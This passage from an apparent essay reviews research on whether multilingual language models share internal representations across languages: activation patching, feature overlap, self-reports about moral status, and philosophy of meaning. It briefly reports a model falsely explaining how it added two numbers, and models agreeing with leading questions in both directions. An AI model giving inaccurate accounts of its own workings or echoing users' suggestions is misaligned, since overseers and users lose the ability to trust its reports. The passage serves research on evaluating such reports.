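These problems are especially serious when someone asks a model about its own preferences or experiences, because there is no answer key. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) argues that such reports could become useful evidence but are not yet reliable. A model may write "I am in pain" because people often write it, or deny having feelings because its developer rewarded denials. In either case, it could give the same answer in every language, and a tester would learn about its training, not its experiences.

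Perez and Long propose to train models on questions about themselves that researchers can check, such as which of two subjects the model knows more about. They would leave some kinds of question out of the training to test whether the skill carries over, and only then ask about desires or pain. As with consistency training, success on new kinds of question is much better evidence than success on the kinds used in training.

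They would also ask leading questions in both directions, such as "You're conscious, right?" and "You're not conscious, right?" A model that agrees with both is following the user's suggestion. A model that gives the same report each time passes this check, but a model playing a character with a fixed script would pass too.

Perez and Long propose testing whether self-knowledge affects the reports by training a second model on similar questions about the outside world. If 60 percent of the first model's answers report preferences and only 30 percent of the second's do, the extra reports might come from what the first model had learned about itself. Perez and Long are not confident that the approach will work. They also recommend looking for an internal state that could plausibly cause the report, such as a prediction of low reward that leads to a report of pain.

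## What shared internal representations add

Todd's test compares answers on the grounds that people cannot read the vectors inside a model, but researchers can now partly read them. This helps show whether a model has one store of information for English and German or two separate stores. Answers alone cannot settle that, because two stores that happened to agree could produce the same answers as one store to every question a tester asks.

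### Activations and features

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Each layer updates a vector of thousands of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, are the model's internal state while it processes a particular text. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that appear when the text involves something recognizable, such as a French quotation mark or the idea of smallness.

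To find features, researchers usually train a second program to reproduce the model's internal activity from a long list of patterns, using only a few at a time. They then label each pattern by looking at the passages in which it is strongest. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a program with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

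### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues had the model complete the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language from cues such as the style of the quotation marks and helped select "large" or its French or Chinese equivalent. They describe this as a combination of invariance and equivariance, because the idea of largeness stays the same while the word changes with the language.

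The sharing was partial. Of the 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the most influential features in all three.

The researchers then replaced one group of features at a time.

| Features removed | Features added | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the question |
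| Smallness | Heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the question |
| The original language | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

Features from an English prompt would be unlikely to work in French and Chinese if the model had a separate store for each language. However, the researchers had to add the synonym features at six times their normal strength, which put the model in a state it would not reach by itself.

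To measure how often languages share features, the researchers also compared paragraphs with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. For example, if two passages each activate 14 features and have 8 in common, they activate 20 different features, so the overlap is 8/20, or 0.4. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers. The first and last layers, which handle the words going in and out, were much more specific to each language.

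According to a summary by Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. The increase was especially large between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the idea that larger models rely less on the form of the words.

### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

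A feature that appears in several languages might still play no part in the answer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) similarly warns that probes can read information from a model that never uses it. Researchers therefore have to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes, as in the earlier umbrella example.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, did this by copying activations between prompts in Llama 2 7B, a model with 32 layers:

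1. Ask the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and record the activations for the last token at one layer.
2. Ask it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese.
3. At the same layer, replace the second prompt's activations for the last token with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model finish, and check which word it considers most likely.

The result depended on the layer.

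| Layer of the replacement | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In layers 12 to 16, the replacement changed the language of the answer but not the concept. The model had apparently determined the language before the word.

This does not show that "book" has the same representation in every language. The model could have one representation for the German word and another for the French word, with a separate route for translating between each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the activations for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Suppose the activations for a word are the sum of a part for the concept, c, and a part for the language, l. Then

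average = c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅)/5

Researchers averaged a model's activations for "book" across several languages and inserted the average where the model had read the French word for "lemon". The model then gave the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when the activations came from a single language. If each language had its own unrelated representation of "book", the average should have been a jumble. Instead, averaging preserved the concept while blurring the differences between languages. The researchers found the same improvement in other models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

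One of the five words was already in Chinese, so the model may have partly copied it. A further experiment makes copying a less likely explanation. The researchers inserted averages taken only over non-English words into prompts that asked for a definition in English. The definitions were about as good as those the model wrote when it saw the English word, or slightly better.

Copying activations can also have effects unrelated to a particular concept. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) controlled for this with multiple-choice questions about short passages. They chose questions that the model Gemma 3 4B got right in one language and wrong in another, then copied activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. At layer 17 this raised accuracy to 71 percent. Activations from a successful attempt at a different question raised it to only 26 percent,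 about the level of guessing.

The improvement therefore depended on something specific to the question. But the researchers copied the activations from just before the model answered, so these may have carried little more than the chosen letter, such as "C". That would be evidence of a shared answer but not of a shared understanding of the passage.

### Keeping different meanings apart

A model that represented every sentence in the same way would be perfectly invariant under translation, like the program that always answers "yes". *Invariant Features in Language Models* therefore sets two requirements. Let Φ(x) be the model's activations for a sentence x. If x₁ and x₂ are paraphrases and x₃ has a different meaning, then

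Φ(x₁) ≈ Φ(x₂), but Φ(x₁) ≉ Φ(x₃)

The researchers wrote 1,400 sets of sentences to test this. One set starts with "What is the official language of France?" A paraphrase asks which language "holds official status" there, while a sentence with a different meaning asks about the national currency. For each set, the researchers looked for the parts of the activations with the highest value of

variation when the meaning changes ÷ variation when only the wording changes

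They then replaced those parts with the corresponding parts from another sentence and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. On a scale where 0 means no change, the effect in nine models was at most 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, at least 0.34 when it came from the same set but had a different meaning, and at least 0.97 when it came from a different set.

Some of this contrast follows from the method, which selects parts that hardly differ between paraphrases. Replacing such a part with nearly the same numbers can't change much. But the researchers tested on new paraphrases, so the pattern extends beyond the sentences they used to find it.

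Replacing the remaining activations, which were supposed to reflect only wording, also changed the predictions, so meaning and wording were not fully separate. The method also finds different parts of the model for each set of sentences, so it did not identify a single place where meaning is stored. The researchers leave multilingual text to later work.

### Partial sharing and the pull of English

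In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) measured how much each kind of change affects a model's features. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so a researcher can change only the script. The table gives the average overlap for 300 sentences across all layers of Gemma 3 27B.

| What differs | Example | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
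| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

An overlap of 0.39 is low, but rewording an English sentence already reduces the overlap to 0.63. Serbian and Russian are related, so the figure for language alone is probably higher than it would be for more distant languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that models use shared mechanisms for grammar across 15 languages, and that the sharing depends on how similar the languages are.

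English often has a special role. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for largeness have a stronger direct connection to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages, and Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. Qian and Scherrer found that in Gemma, a general signal for English appeared just before the content of the answer, and the model selected a particular other language only several layers later.

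*The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a model that describes pictures. Changing the activations by about a third of one percent switched all its Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese responses to English, and the descriptions remained usable. No change in the opposite direction restored both the original language and quality.

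If a model's answers match because it converts German into something close to English internally, the match is still evidence of a single view, as it would be for a person who translates in their head. But the view might be one that English expresses easily. Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, and note that they did not study words such as *Waldeinsamkeit*, the German word for a feeling of solitude and closeness to nature in the woods.

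A model can develop representations shared across languages without being trained on English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese only. Its middle layers were as multilingual as those of models trained mostly on English.

Harrasse and colleagues also studied questions that models answered correctly in English but not in other languages. They traced the failures partly to weak features in the late layers, which turn concepts into words. A model can therefore have the right concept and still give the wrong answer in German, which is another reason to reject the necessity claim.

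### Measures, labels and imperfect tools

The amount of sharing depends on how researchers measure it. If two passages have 14 features each and 8 are the same, they share 57 percent by one measure (8 of 14) but 40 percent by another (8 of the 20 distinct features). Lindsey and colleagues counted features that were active anywhere in a paragraph, while Karne counted only those active at the end of a sentence, so their scores are not comparable. When Karne averaged over the whole sentence, the order of the results stayed the same, but the method no longer clearly separated related sentences from unrelated ones.

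Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also reports that overlap between translations increased with the length of the passage. Longer passages give irrelevant features more chances to appear, which could have caused the increase, so the researchers compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first ones when the paragraphs were translations of each other, but less when the paragraphs were unrelated. The researchers think the model builds a fuller representation as it processes more text, which would make overlap a better sign of shared meaning in longer texts.

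A shared feature also has to be interpreted, and researchers often have a language model label it from passages that activate it. Karne tested features whose labels described a topic or meaning, and found that they failed to activate on the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in English. They also failed up to 1.35 times as often when the same sentences were written in Cyrillic rather than Latin letters. A label such as "deception" may therefore be accurate only for languages and scripts that were common in training. Karne notes that the gap between languages may be exaggerated, because the features were chosen for responding to English and Russian.

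The problem of relabelling would remain even with better labels. A feature that responds to "small" and its French and Chinese equivalents shows that the model groups these words together, but people decide that the group is about size. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that the feature gets part of its meaning from its role, since combining it with a feature for opposites leads to "large". Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that numbers with this structure could represent something else entirely.

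The tools miss a great deal. Lindsey and colleagues gained a satisfying understanding of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among the successes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully breaking models down into understandable parts. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey considers these tools useful but not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

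*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. A copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the description is true, so the method could in principle have the same weakness as round-trip translation, where a bad intermediate text can still produce the original when translated back. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked important findings with other methods.

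Some researchers are more optimistic about reading networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues for the working hypothesis that people can understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, without first training another program to extract features.

### Whether the inside matters to meaning

Suppose a model with one store and a model with two would give the same answers to every possible question in every situation. Philosophers disagree about whether any remaining difference between them could be a difference in meaning.

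Quine would say that shared internal representations could not settle any question about meaning that behaviour leaves open, because he thought there was nothing more to meaning than people could learn from behaviour. Someone who agrees with him can still use internal evidence to predict how a system will answer questions nobody has asked it. For example, if the same features for smallness contribute to answers in English, French and Chinese, further training that damages those features will probably cause mistakes in all three languages.

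Other philosophers think what a system means depends partly on how it produces its words. The best-known argument for this view is Block's lookup table, which could answer as well as a person while only retrieving stored lines. For someone persuaded by this example, the experiments on "small" and "book" are more direct evidence than any consistency score, because they show that the model combines concepts instead of looking up whole answers. Neither kind of evidence would persuade Searle, who thinks no program is enough for meaning.

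Human bilinguals give us reason to doubt that words in two languages need shared internal representations to have meaning. Suppose a brain scan showed that one person used the same cells for "bread" and *Brot*, while another used different cells. We would not conclude that the second person meant nothing by *Brot*. Someone who ties meaning to internal states can accept this, because each set of cells could represent bread. Shared representations are therefore better evidence that a model's English and German answers express a single view than that the answers mean anything.

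A behavioural view has to explain why some facts about how a system works seem relevant and others do not. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimates the total and one that works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Its explanation was false, but few people would conclude that it meant something unusual by "plus". A supporter of the behavioural view can say that this is because it gives the right sums. A supporter of the internal view has to say that the difference between two methods of adding does not matter, but the difference between adding and looking up an answer does. Both views therefore have to choose which differences to ignore.

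The two views are not always easy to separate, because internal states can be defined by what they dispose a model to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies internal states by the words they make a model more likely to write, on average, across a thousand texts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, this method found states associated with "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

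None of these experiments examined moral verdicts, which were Todd's main interest. A researcher could start with the story about a couple showering together, where a model blamed the woman who objected when the story was in English but excused her when it was in Chinese. The researcher would copy activations from the English version into the Chinese one at the words that describe the family, before the model reached a verdict. If this changed the verdict, and activations from an unrelated English story did not, the model probably made different assumptions about the family in the two languages. If copying changed the verdict only at a later point, the model may have judged the same situation by different standards. The result could help a supporter of the behavioural view predict the model's verdicts on new stories, and help a supporter of the internal view work out what "wrong" means to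 the model in each language.
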